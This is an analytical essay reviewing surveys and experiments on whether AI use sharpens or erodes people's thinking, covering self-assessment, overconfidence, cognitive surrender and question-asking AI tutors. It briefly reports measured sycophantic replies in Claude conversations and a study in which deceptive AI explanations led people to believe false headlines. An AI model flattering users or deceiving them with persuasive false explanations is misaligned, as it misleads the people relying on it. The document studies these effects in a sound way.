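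Anthropic also adjusted for a problem similar to yes-saying, that some people rate themselves highly on everything. According to 虎嗅网, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear after this adjustment, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened. Gray Sky AI's question about sharper thinking is closest to capability, so the Vesela gap would probably shrink too if the company made the same adjustment.

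Random measurement error can also make a relationship look weaker than it is. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's scales have an internal consistency, or Cronbach's alpha, of 0.60 to 0.69. Alpha reflects how closely a person's answers to the statements in one scale agree, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. If both scales had a reliability of 0.65, random error alone would reduce a true correlation of 0.55 to a measured 0.36. The real link between intentionality and self-knowledge could therefore be stronger or weaker than the published figure, depending on which kind of error is larger.

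Anthropic itself suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may be quicker to open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend. In both explanations, the state of mind comes before the way of using AI.

### The fall in felt capability

Among the 624 people who answered twice, the average capability score fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only significant change in the four wellbeing scores. The average would fall by the same 0.09 if nine in every hundred people dropped by a full point and everyone else stayed the same.

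Agreement fell most, by 0.12, on the statement about building new knowledge and skills. In March, 92% of users had agreed with it. Someone who moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" on that statement still believes they are learning. Anthropic suggests that people may have felt they were progressing more slowly than before, which would be a much milder change than losing abilities.

Capability fell most among 18- to 24-year-olds, by 0.27 points, three times the overall fall of 0.09. 凤凰网 gives 0.27 as the fall on the statement about new skills alone, but 0.27 is only a little over twice the overall fall on that statement, 0.12. The same article reports a smaller decline among 25- to 34-year-olds, little change between 35 and 54, and a slight rise among those 55 and over.

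Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. September is also when many young people start a course or a new job, and a first week among more experienced colleagues can make people feel less capable. The study had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, so it could not show whether they felt the same way in September. It also did not test anyone's skills.

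Anthropic compared the answers of the 624 people who responded in September with their own earlier answers, so the fall can't be due merely to the other 1,568 dropping out of the sample. But the low response makes it harder to tell whether the fall applies to users in general. If people who were struggling were more willing to answer again, the average user may not have felt any less capable.

Faisal quotes Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers, who told Al Jazeera that Anthropic could easily have used validated measures instead of writing its own. Allem also questioned whether Anthropic's results apply to other people. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pointed to the conflict of interest but said the findings matched his own observations.

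### Skills gained and lost

Anthropic interviewed 535 of its users about capability. Of these, 80% described at least one skill they had gained or improved, 15% described at least one that had declined, and 29% had handed a skill over to AI. The published Vesela results do not cover lost skills.

Age made a large difference here too. A quarter of 18- to 24-year-olds reported a decline in at least one skill, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. This is somewhat surprising, since young people have had less time to acquire skills and so might have fewer to lose. Perhaps they are more alert to the problem, or perhaps recently learned skills fade faster, but the interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations.

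The 80% looks less impressive alongside other results from the same interviews. 虎嗅网 reports that, in a broader classification of what people said about their abilities, 17% said they had learned skills from AI that were truly their own, and 13% felt that their abilities had weakened or that they had become dependent. Relying on AI was involved in 69% of the descriptions of new skills, compared with 39% for improvements to existing skills. Someone who builds an app by instructing Claude can do something new, but perhaps only while Claude is available.

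People mentioned writing code line by line 125 times. In 31% of these mentions it was a skill they had gained, in 32% one they had handed to AI, and in 17% one that was declining. Anthropic suggests that the outcome depends on prior experience, since AI gives beginners a way into programming, while experienced programmers stop practising.

Analysing problems and making judgements were among the abilities people most often said had improved, but independent thinking came second among the declining skills, with 16% of the mentions. That is only about 18 descriptions, since declines made up about 110 (9%) of the 1,221 collected. Nearly four in ten of the people who mentioned independent thinking said theirs had weakened. These numbers are small, but they show that users distinguish between analysing a problem well and doing so without help. Gray Sky AI did not make that distinction when it asked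 about sharper thinking, at least as Lagonsin reports the question.

People who had lost a skill or handed one over to AI did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than other respondents rated theirs. Anthropic suggests they may have begun to count what AI can do among their own abilities. If so, a Vesela respondent who solves more problems with a chatbot's help might sincerely report sharper thinking even if their unaided performance has not improved.

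In another result, users who rated their own capability highly were more inclined to hand tasks to Claude outright than to work on them together. This is in some tension with the idea that people should get AI to work through problems with them, but it does not contradict the Vesela finding on skipped learning. Confident people may take on larger projects and delegate more of them, and a manager can feel highly capable despite having skipped learning many things.

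### Relationships and flattery

In the Vesela survey, 73% of respondents had used AI for something involving another person in their life. Anthropic instead asked 578 users in interviews whether AI had changed their relationships, and 48% said it had not. Another 10% used it to process emotions or understand other people, and 8% to prepare for conversations. On the negative side, 7% had begun turning to AI instead of asking other people for help, and 5% described friction or distance. Using AI for something that involves another person, such as drafting a message to a sister, is evidently much more common than feeling that it has changed the relationship.

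Anthropic also looked for sycophancy in the conversations themselves. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained clearly sycophantic replies. Part of the difference arose because women and men had different kinds of conversation. By September the figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%, which Anthropic thinks may be partly due to its work on reducing sycophancy.

These percentages are far below the 53% of Vesela respondents who said AI had gone along with them when it was no help. But Anthropic counted conversations, while Gray Sky AI counted people, and a low rate per conversation is compatible with a majority of users remembering an example. If each conversation carried an independent 2.6% risk of a sycophantic reply, about 73% of people would meet one within 50 conversations. At 0.5%, about 22% would.

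### What users raise without prompting

Anthropic had already collected a much larger set of interviews in December 2025, when it invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude about AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers the 80,508 people who took part, from 159 countries. The interviewer asked what they would like AI to do for them, whether it had taken a step towards that, and how its development might go against their values. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

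A third of the participants (33%) mentioned benefits for learning, and most of them had experienced those benefits first-hand (30% of all participants). Cognitive atrophy from relying on AI came up less often (17%), and only about half of those who mentioned it had seen it first-hand (8% of all participants), which could include seeing it in somebody else.

The fixed questions did not mention thinking skills, so the 17% are people for whom the subject came up on its own. Many others might have agreed if asked directly. The answers probably leaned positive, because the interview began with people's hopes and every participant had found Claude useful enough to keep an account.

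More than half of students reported learning benefits, the highest share of any group. But 16% of students also described signs of atrophy, as did 24% of teachers, who had presumably seen it in their students. Among people in skilled trades, 45% had experienced learning benefits and only 4% had seen atrophy. Anthropic suggests that AI may help most when people choose to learn, and less in institutions where they are more likely to use it as a shortcut. If that is right, AI would tend to look better in the Vesela survey, which covers only personal use, than in a survey that included homework.

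The results for decisions were less favourable. Participants mentioned AI's help with decisions in 22% of interviews, but 37% said that its unreliability made it harder to decide well. Of the five pairs of benefits and harms that Anthropic examined, this was the only one in which participants mentioned the harm more often than the benefit.

### Young adults, and what adults want for teenagers

A survey of nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28 found that 79% believed AI makes people lazier and 62% were concerned that it makes people less smart. Researchers at the Wharton business school led the survey with Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, and finished it in October 2025. Rogelberg describes it in *Gen Z believes using AI is making their colleagues dumb and lazy*, a *Fortune* article from November 2026.

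Both questions were about people in general, so respondents could agree while thinking of classmates or, as in the article's headline, colleagues rather than themselves. That may partly explain why 79% is so much higher than the 25% of 18- to 24-year-olds in Anthropic's survey who said that one of their own skills had declined. Anthropic's respondents had also chosen to use Claude, and most viewed AI favourably.

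Young people are using AI despite their worries about it. Rogelberg cites Pew Research Center figures from June 2026 showing that 66% of adults under 30 had used a chatbot, up from 55% in 2024. Yet 37% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on them over the next 20 years, the highest share of any age group. Anthropic found a similar pattern among its customers, with 75% of 18- to 24-year-olds positive about AI, compared with 89% of those aged 55 and over. The youngest group also had the lowest average score for intentionality, 3.54 out of five, while people aged 65 and over averaged 4.50.

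These results may help explain why only 19% of Vesela respondents would want a teenager in their life to use an AI that gives quick answers. Adults who share the Wharton respondents' worries, or have heard them from teachers, would have reason to prefer something else. But the only teenagers in the Wharton survey were 18 or 19, as were those in Anthropic's youngest group. Neither result shows what a 14-year-old wants from AI, or whether one would use a version that kept asking questions.

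### How many people use AI to think better?

Daily users who say that AI has sharpened their thinking may not have been using it for that purpose. Verasight's *Most Americans never use AI to sharpen how they think* (2026) comes closer to measuring purpose. On 11 May, the survey company asked 1,000 US adults how often they used AI "to improve the way you think about thinking", on a scale from 1 for never to 5 for daily. Of these, 46% answered never and 7% answered daily.

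The headline is wrong in two ways. First, the share who answered "never" is below half, even after adding the 3.3-point margin of error. Second, Verasight asked about thinking about thinking, which is narrower than thinking in general. Psychologists call it metacognition, and it includes noticing that one tends to decide too quickly. A person who asks a chatbot to find holes in a business plan is trying to think better about the plan, but might reasonably answer "never" to Verasight's question.

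Other respondents may have interpreted the question more loosely. Pew Research Center found that about half of US adults use chatbots, so if 54% used AI for metacognition, they would include practically every chatbot user and some people who don't use chatbots. It seems more likely that many of the 42% who chose 2 or 3 were unsure what the question meant, or were counting AI in search engines and other products. Verasight labelled only the two ends of the scale.

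If about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, the 7% of adults who say they use AI every day to improve how they think about thinking make up at most about 27% of daily users. So this is probably a minority habit even among daily users, the group that Gray Sky AI surveyed.

### Where the results can be compared

| Source | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesela | 800 US adults who use AI daily for personal reasons | Change in their own thinking | 76% sharper if AI had challenged them, 48% if not |
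| 虎嗅网, on Anthropic's skills interviews | 535 Claude users | Changes in their own skills | 80% gained or improved one, 15% reported a decline |
| Anthropic, on its 2025 interviews | 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries | Hopes and worries about AI | 33% raised learning benefits, 17% cognitive atrophy |
| Rogelberg, on the Wharton-led survey | Nearly 2,500 US adults aged 18 to 28 | Effect of AI on people in general | 79% said it makes people lazier |
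| Verasight | 1,000 US adults | How often they use AI to improve how they think about thinking | 46% never |

When these surveys ask users about themselves, gains come up more often than losses. Anthropic's interviews and the Vesela survey both found this, despite differences in country, product and type of question. The Solitaire Bliss poll is an exception, with more people feeling foggier than sharper. The Solitaire Bliss and Vesela results each suit their sponsor, but this does not prove that either company biased them, because a company is more likely to commission a poll on a subject where it expects a welcome answer. By contrast, Anthropic published a fall in its own customers' sense of capability.

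Young adults are gloomier about AI in both Pew Research Center's and Anthropic's surveys, and they more often report that a skill has declined. Gray Sky AI has not published an age breakdown of the Vesela results, so it is unclear whether young daily users also report less sharpening or more skipped learning. With 800 respondents, it could probably publish at least a rough one.

The figures for loss (58%, 15% and 8%) measure different things, so they don't show that Vesela's heavy delegators are several times worse off than Claude users. The 58% had skipped learning something at least once. The 15% described a skill of their own that had declined, and the 8% mentioned first-hand experience of cognitive atrophy, in themselves or someone else, in an interview about other things. One person could fit all three descriptions, or only the first.

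None of the other surveys compares users whose AI had challenged them with users whose AI had not, as Vesela did. Anthropic could come closest because it has the conversations and has already counted the sycophantic replies in them. It could use much the same method to count replies that dispute what a user has said, then check whether users who received more of these replies in the spring felt more capable in September.

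## Can people tell whether AI has sharpened their thinking?

Gray Sky AI's question about sharper thinking, as published, does not distinguish between reasoning better with a chatbot and reasoning better alone. Most experiments on AI and self-assessment concern reasoning with a chatbot. In some of them, people were almost exactly right, on average, about AI's effect, while in others they got its direction wrong.

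### Two kinds of performance

People can perform differently with AI than without it, and they can be over- or underconfident about either performance. Suppose someone solves 13 of 20 reasoning problems with a chatbot and would solve 9 alone, but believes the numbers are 17 and 12. They overrate themselves both times, yet they are right that the chatbot helps. If a year of practice with chatbots raises their score with the chatbot to 15 but leaves their unaided score at 9, their thinking has become sharper only when they have the chatbot.

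Better finished work doesn't prove better reasoning either. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, randomly assigned classes totalling 1,053 first-year students to get ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, both or neither. The students then wrote a short recommendation on how a university shop could reach more alumni. ChatGPT alone raised the average rating by about 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 in the group with neither. But it did not lead students to explain why their proposals should work or say when they would fail. The training led students to do both but didn't raise the ratings. A student with ChatGPT who judged by the finished text could easily have believed their reasoning had improved.

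### Guessing one's own score

The numbers in the example above are close to real averages. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, a US entrance exam. In the first experiment, 246 people had ChatGPT open beside the questions and had to consult it at least once per problem. On average they solved 13.0 problems but guessed they had solved 16.5.

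The second experiment added a group without AI and promised both groups a bonus for guessing their scores accurately.

| Group | People | Average score | Average guess | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their performance by almost the same amount with and without AI. This result doesn't fit the title of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In the first experiment, AI had appeared to double the overestimate, but that estimate relied on a comparison with people from an earlier study, who had taken the test under different conditions.

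ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and guesses by 3.5, so the guesses alone would have given an almost exact estimate of its benefit. Similarly, overconfidence shared equally by all daily users would leave most of the Vesela gap unexplained. Overconfidence could explain the gap only if users whose AI had challenged them overrated themselves more than the others did.

Self-rated technical knowledge of AI might have that effect. People who rated theirs higher overestimated their scores more, although they scored no better. They may also know how to get a chatbot to argue with them. But the correlation between self-rated knowledge and overestimation was only about 0.2 in both experiments, which is too weak to explain much of a 28-point gap by itself.

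Individual guesses were much less reliable than the group averages. Among people with ChatGPT in the second experiment, guesses and scores correlated at only 0.34. People were only slightly more confident in their right answers (86 out of 100) than in their wrong ones (83). Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one would have the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without AI the figure was 61%, so AI did not noticeably weaken people's already poor ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

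Without AI, low scorers overestimated themselves far more than high scorers did, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, the two groups overestimated themselves by more similar amounts, probably because many people's scores depended more on ChatGPT's ability than on their own. ChatGPT averaged 13.65 alone on the problems, slightly more than the people using it. In the first experiment, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by pasting in the question and accepting the answer.

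### When the AI is wrong

ChatGPT solved about two-thirds of those problems, so trusting it usually led to the right answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the AI's accuracy, using seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

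In the first of three experiments, people working alone got 46% of the problems right. Those who could consult the chatbot got 71% right on problems where it gave the right answer, and about 32% where it gave the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the problems, and when it was wrong they followed it 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep reasoning about it themselves.

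Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51%, averaged over the problems where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong, so a little under half of the extra confidence matched a real improvement. But people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident, which suggests that they mostly failed to notice the errors.

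Payment and feedback helped people reject the chatbot's wrong answers. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without payment or feedback. Personal decisions rarely come with such feedback. For example, someone who turns down a job on a chatbot's advice never learns how the job would have gone.

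Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. For the AI advice, they chose Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got nearly all such questions wrong.

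In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask AI declined 6%. The model had failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time people without AI declined 44%, and people who could ask it declined 3%. In the remaining three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

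| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the experiments, unpaid people with AI were right about a third as often as unpaid people without it (9.2% against 27.5%). Some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out, because only replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses would have left the number of right answers unchanged. In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants answered 87% of questions wrongly with AI, compared with 40% without it.

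Only the third experiment measured confidence. Unpaid people without AI had an average confidence of 30 out of 100, close to the 28% of answers they got right. Unpaid people with AI had an average confidence of 76 but got only 10% right. Marcoccia and colleagues say in their summary that confidence nearly doubled. This is true of the paid groups, where it was 38 without AI and 74 with it, but among unpaid people it was about two and a half times as high with AI.

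Paying people for accuracy helped somewhat. In the fourth experiment, it reduced the average number of requests for AI advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six. It also raised the share of right answers among people with AI in all three experiments, though never to the level of people without AI. Under the fourth experiment's payment rule, the average person with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for the average person without it.

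### What deliberately wrong advice can show

If the AI had always been right, people who accepted its answers would have become both more confident and more accurate, and it would have been hard to tell whether they had checked anything. By including wrong advice, these experiments show that a false answer from an AI can greatly increase people's confidence, and that people often don't notice it is false.

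Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the fall in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was usually wrong. This argument is too strong, since participants did not know the tool was unreliable. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who thinks the AI is right three times in four, which is roughly how confident people were, should answer every question. Their mistake was to trust this AI on these questions, and anyone whose own chatbot usually gets film trivia right had some reason to trust it.

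The design also cannot show how AI affects accuracy in ordinary use. In July 2026, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. With one of those models, participants might have scored well above 28% and had good reason to be confident. The questions tested memory for trivia in a single sitting, so the results are weak evidence about whether months of AI use change how someone reasons.

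### Programmers and their speed

People can misjudge AI's effect even on something as concrete as how long a task takes. In early 2025, the research organisation METR ran a trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review paper, reports that the programmers were 19% slower with AI but believed they were 20% faster. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so even at the lower end the programmers were wrong about the direction of the effect.

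That trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of the tools. METR started a second one in August 2025. For the ten programmers who returned from the first, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they withheld some tasks for the same reason.

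METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. Programmers' belief that AI speeds them up may therefore have become true without their getting any better at judging whether it does.

The programmers do seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor at judging how much. A blogger, TFD (2026), reanalysed the second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that programmers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

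### Beliefs and results compared

The table compares how AI changed people's beliefs about their performance with how it changed the performance itself. For the first three experiments, it shows the difference between people with and without AI.

| Experiment | Difference in belief | Difference in result |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues, second experiment | Guessed 3.5 more problems right out of 20 | Got 3.6 more right |
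| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Confidence 12 points higher | Accuracy 5 points higher |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, third experiment, unpaid | Confidence 46 points higher | Accuracy 18 points lower |
| METR's early 2025 trial | Believed they were 20% faster | Were 19% slower |

In every case, people with AI thought they were doing better. They were right when the AI was usually right, and badly wrong when it gave false answers or didn't suit the work. Feeling that you have improved is therefore weak evidence that you have, unless you also know how good the AI was at the task.

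One likely reason is that people judge by how easily an answer comes. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reviews older research in which students became overconfident about material that felt easy to process, and argues that the features students like most in an AI tutor may reduce useful struggle. According to *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026), instant answers also remove the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work.

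### Beliefs about unaided ability

Those four comparisons all concern work people did with AI. There is less evidence about how AI affects people's beliefs about their unaided ability, and it is less worrying. In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how many of the 20 problems they would solve without AI. The average guess was 11.6 both before and after the test, so working with ChatGPT for most of an hour had not raised people's opinion of their own ability. They were probably overestimating it already, since the 3,543 people in the earlier study averaged 9.5 without AI.

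In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a final test marked out of six points, and on average they predicted too low. People without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 points, and those who had AI and no further support did so by 0.5 points. The differences among the study's five groups were small enough to be due to chance. People often overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, so test difficulty may explain why these results differ from those of Fernandes and colleagues.

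There is some evidence the other way. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, who found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things themselves. Someone who has talked through hundreds of problems with a chatbot might similarly lose track of which ideas were theirs. But regular use does not always inflate people's opinion of themselves, since felt capability fell among Claude users.

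### What people may notice that tests miss

Daily users can judge from months of their own behaviour, which a short test can't capture. They may have begun to list the alternatives before making a decision, or to wait a day before answering an angry message. Neither habit would raise their score much on film trivia or the bat-and-ball problem. AI use could plausibly increase the number of options people consider, since Asirvatham and colleagues found that students with ChatGPT put more ideas into their recommendations. However, the ideas were not much more varied, and the students had access to ChatGPT at the time.

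Self-reports can be good evidence about habits even when they are poor evidence about ability. To say whether they asked anyone's opinion before their last large purchase, people only have to remember what they did. To say whether they have become sharper, they have to judge how well they think now, judge how well they thought before they used AI, and compare the two:

reported change = real change + change in the error of self-assessment

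People who have always overrated their judgement by the same amount can still report accurately whether it has improved, because the error cancels when they compare past and present. But few people have a record of how well they reasoned two years ago. They may instead infer it from a belief that AI helps, or from one vivid occasion when AI changed their mind.

Some Vesela respondents may have meant by "sharper" that they had gained a new habit, such as considering more alternatives before deciding, and they may well be right about that. Such a habit does not guarantee better decisions, because a person can consider five options and still choose badly. But if 76% of the challenged users had said they now consider more alternatives, that figure would be easier to trust and to check than one about sharpness.

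### A before-and-after measure of judgement

Researchers could test people's reasoning before they take up AI, or a new way of using it, and again several months later. They would need a randomly assigned comparison group, because people tend to do better the second time they take a test. Both times, everyone would solve one set of problems with AI and a comparable set without it, and guess their score on each. If AI has sharpened people's thinking in a way that lasts when they work without it, their unaided scores should rise more than the comparison group's.

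The problems should allow "I don't know" as an answer and ask for a confidence rating. Confidence can be scored with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The averages for unpaid people in Marcoccia and colleagues' third experiment give two examples. Someone who always says 30% and is right 28% of the time gets 0.20. Someone who always says 76% and is right 10% of the time, like the average AI user in that group, gets 0.53, which is worse than the score for saying 50% every time.

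Researchers can score parts of everyday judgement even though it has no answer key. Participants could write down how they would decide whether to accept a job in another city. Raters who don't know which group a person belongs to could then count the alternatives considered, look for reasons against the preferred option, and check whether the writer says what would change their mind. Asirvatham and colleagues similarly scored students' reasoning separately from the quality of their recommendations. Following real decisions for a year would also show how they turned out, which a written exercise can't, although luck affects outcomes too.

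At the end, the researchers could ask Gray Sky AI's question and compare the answers with the changes in unaided scores. If people who say they have become sharper improved no more than the rest, the survey's main result would be about how people feel. If they improved more, the self-reports would deserve more weight than they do now.

A few hundred people would be enough for such a study. Unaided scores in Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment had a standard deviation of about 3.6 problems. With that spread, researchers would need around 200 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one problem in 20. If people's first and second scores correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first would cut that to around 100 in each group. Gray Sky AI found 800 daily users for its survey, so recruiting enough people should be feasible, though keeping them in a study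 for several months would be harder and more expensive.

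## Does an AI that questions its users improve their thinking?

The best evidence comes from schools, where researchers have randomly assigned pupils to AI tutors that ask questions and withhold answers. In Turkey, an ordinary chatbot lowered pupils' exam scores, while a tutor of this kind neither lowered nor raised them. Pupils in Sierra Leone made substantial gains in mathematics, and those in Tennessee made small gains, though the tutor may have contributed little to the gains in Tennessee. Experiments on adults come closer to what Gray Sky AI asked about, but they mostly use short tasks with known answers.

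### The case for restraint

Chick told Lagonsin, "There is no replacement for repetition. No shortcut to agency", and hoped that people would leave conversations with "human-aligned AI" trusting their own thinking more. Lagonsin's article does not define the term, which presumably contrasts with AI aligned only with the task. A task-aligned chatbot asked for a resignation letter would write one, while a human-aligned chatbot might first ask what the person hopes will be better in the next job.

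The strongest version of this argument requires AI to question people only some of the time. A question like how long to roast a chicken has a correct answer, and answering it directly doesn't take away any thinking the user wanted to do. Holding back a direct answer makes more sense when the question turns on the user's own values, or when the user is trying to learn. The amount of questioning should also depend on the person. Someone who has spent a month weighing a job offer may need one good objection, while someone who heard about the job an hour ago may need several questions.

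*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument by comparing AI with a mentor. After solving several problems for a student, a good mentor notices that the student is only learning to ask for help, and stops. Current chatbots rarely stop in this way. In trials with 1,222 people, those who used AI for about ten minutes and then lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it.

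The argument also has supporters in business schools. In *How to Use AI Without Eroding Critical Thinking*, Tamisier-Fayard, Evgeniou and Fayard (2026) point out that most companies value employees who question assumptions, yet many introduce AI without considering whether it weakens that habit.

Chick's hope about trust has some support in psychology. Albert Bandura argued that the strongest source of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do a particular thing, is succeeding through their own effort. If he is right, someone who works out a hard decision on their own gains confidence that they would not get from a chatbot's recommendation, even if the chatbot recommended the same choice.

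But greater trust in one's own thinking is only an improvement if that thinking is sound. People in Fernandes and colleagues' second experiment trusted themselves too much even without AI. A better aim would be confidence that matches ability, so an AI that finds a real flaw in someone's plan should leave them less sure of that plan.

### How questioning could help, and how it could fail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in another city. Guided dialogue might take them through four steps:

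1. They retrieve what they already know. The AI asks what they would miss, and they remember that they see their father every Sunday, which they had not mentioned.
2. They commit to a view. Asked which way they lean, they write that they would take the job because of the money. They have now stated a reason, which could turn out to be a bad one.
3. They meet an objection. The AI points out that higher rent would use up most of the extra pay.
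4. They revise. They may find a better reason for going, or decide to stay.

A chatbot that recommended staying without asking questions could also have mentioned the rent. But the person would not have had to recall anything or defend a reason, and might never have mentioned the father. Questioning would sharpen someone's unaided thinking only if they also started taking these steps without an AI prompting them.

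The most obvious risk with an AI that questions its users is that they find it annoying. Someone who wanted a quick opinion and got four questions may switch to a chatbot that answers directly. Questions can also come too early. Someone who has never read a pension statement has no view yet on whether the fees are reasonable, so they will guess if asked.

Leading questions are harder to notice. "Have you thought about how your father will cope?" pushes the user towards staying. The AI's question may also assume something false, such as a rise in rents that never happened. In *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), 589 people judged whether news headlines were true. Deceptive explanations from an AI persuaded them more than honest ones did, and increased belief in false headlines more than a "true" label alone did. The experiment tested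 explanations, but a question can contain the same false claim, and the user may be too busy answering it to check.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends placing questions beside an AI's output to encourage critical thinking. It also warns that measures to reduce overreliance on AI can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the people who will use the system.

### Experiments with adults

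In an early experiment, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive topics were logically valid. Participants received no feedback, an explanation from an AI that was always correct, or similar information framed as a question. They were better at recognising flawed statements with the questions than with explanations or no feedback.

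One example in Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* is the claim that violent video games cause aggression because a player stabbed another after losing at *Counter-Strike*. The AI asked, in effect, whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive. Anyone who answers no has completed the reasoning, but the AI had already found the flaw and pointed to it. The result therefore shows that a well-aimed hint helps people while they have it, but not that they would spot the next flaw alone.

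The gain was also specifically in spotting flawed statements, so part of it could have come from general suspicion. A person who called every statement flawed would catch all the bad arguments but also reject all the good ones. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that the questions made people want to check other sources before making up their minds. That would be a useful habit if it lasted, but greater suspicion would explain it as well as better reasoning would.

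In another experiment, the AI came closer to disagreeing with people. AI systems that help with decisions usually explain only their own reasoning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the AI also predicted a person's likely answer and explained how its own reasoning differed. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than the usual kind did, without making their decisions less accurate.

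This supports Chick's argument better than the experiment on questions does, because people's own skills improved. But the AI in this experiment explained its reasoning and didn't question anyone. Perhaps people improve when they hear why their likely answer is wrong, whether the AI puts this as a question or a statement. If so, a chatbot that says "I disagree, and here is why" might help as much as one trained in guided dialogue. The Vesela survey can't separate the two, because both counted as being challenged.

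### Hints and answers in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest comparison between a plain chatbot and one that withholds answers. The study involved nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils practised it, then took an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

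The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. These required it to ask pupils to show their work, point out mistakes, give as little help as possible at first, and never reveal the full solution. If a pupil typed only the right answer, GPT Tutor asked for an explanation.

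The table adds the estimated effects to the average score of the pupils without AI, with all scores out of 100.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base | 42 | 27 |
| GPT Tutor | 65 | 32 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no clear effect on exam scores (an estimated −0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +2). So the tutor prevented the harm, and any benefit to learning in these sessions was small.

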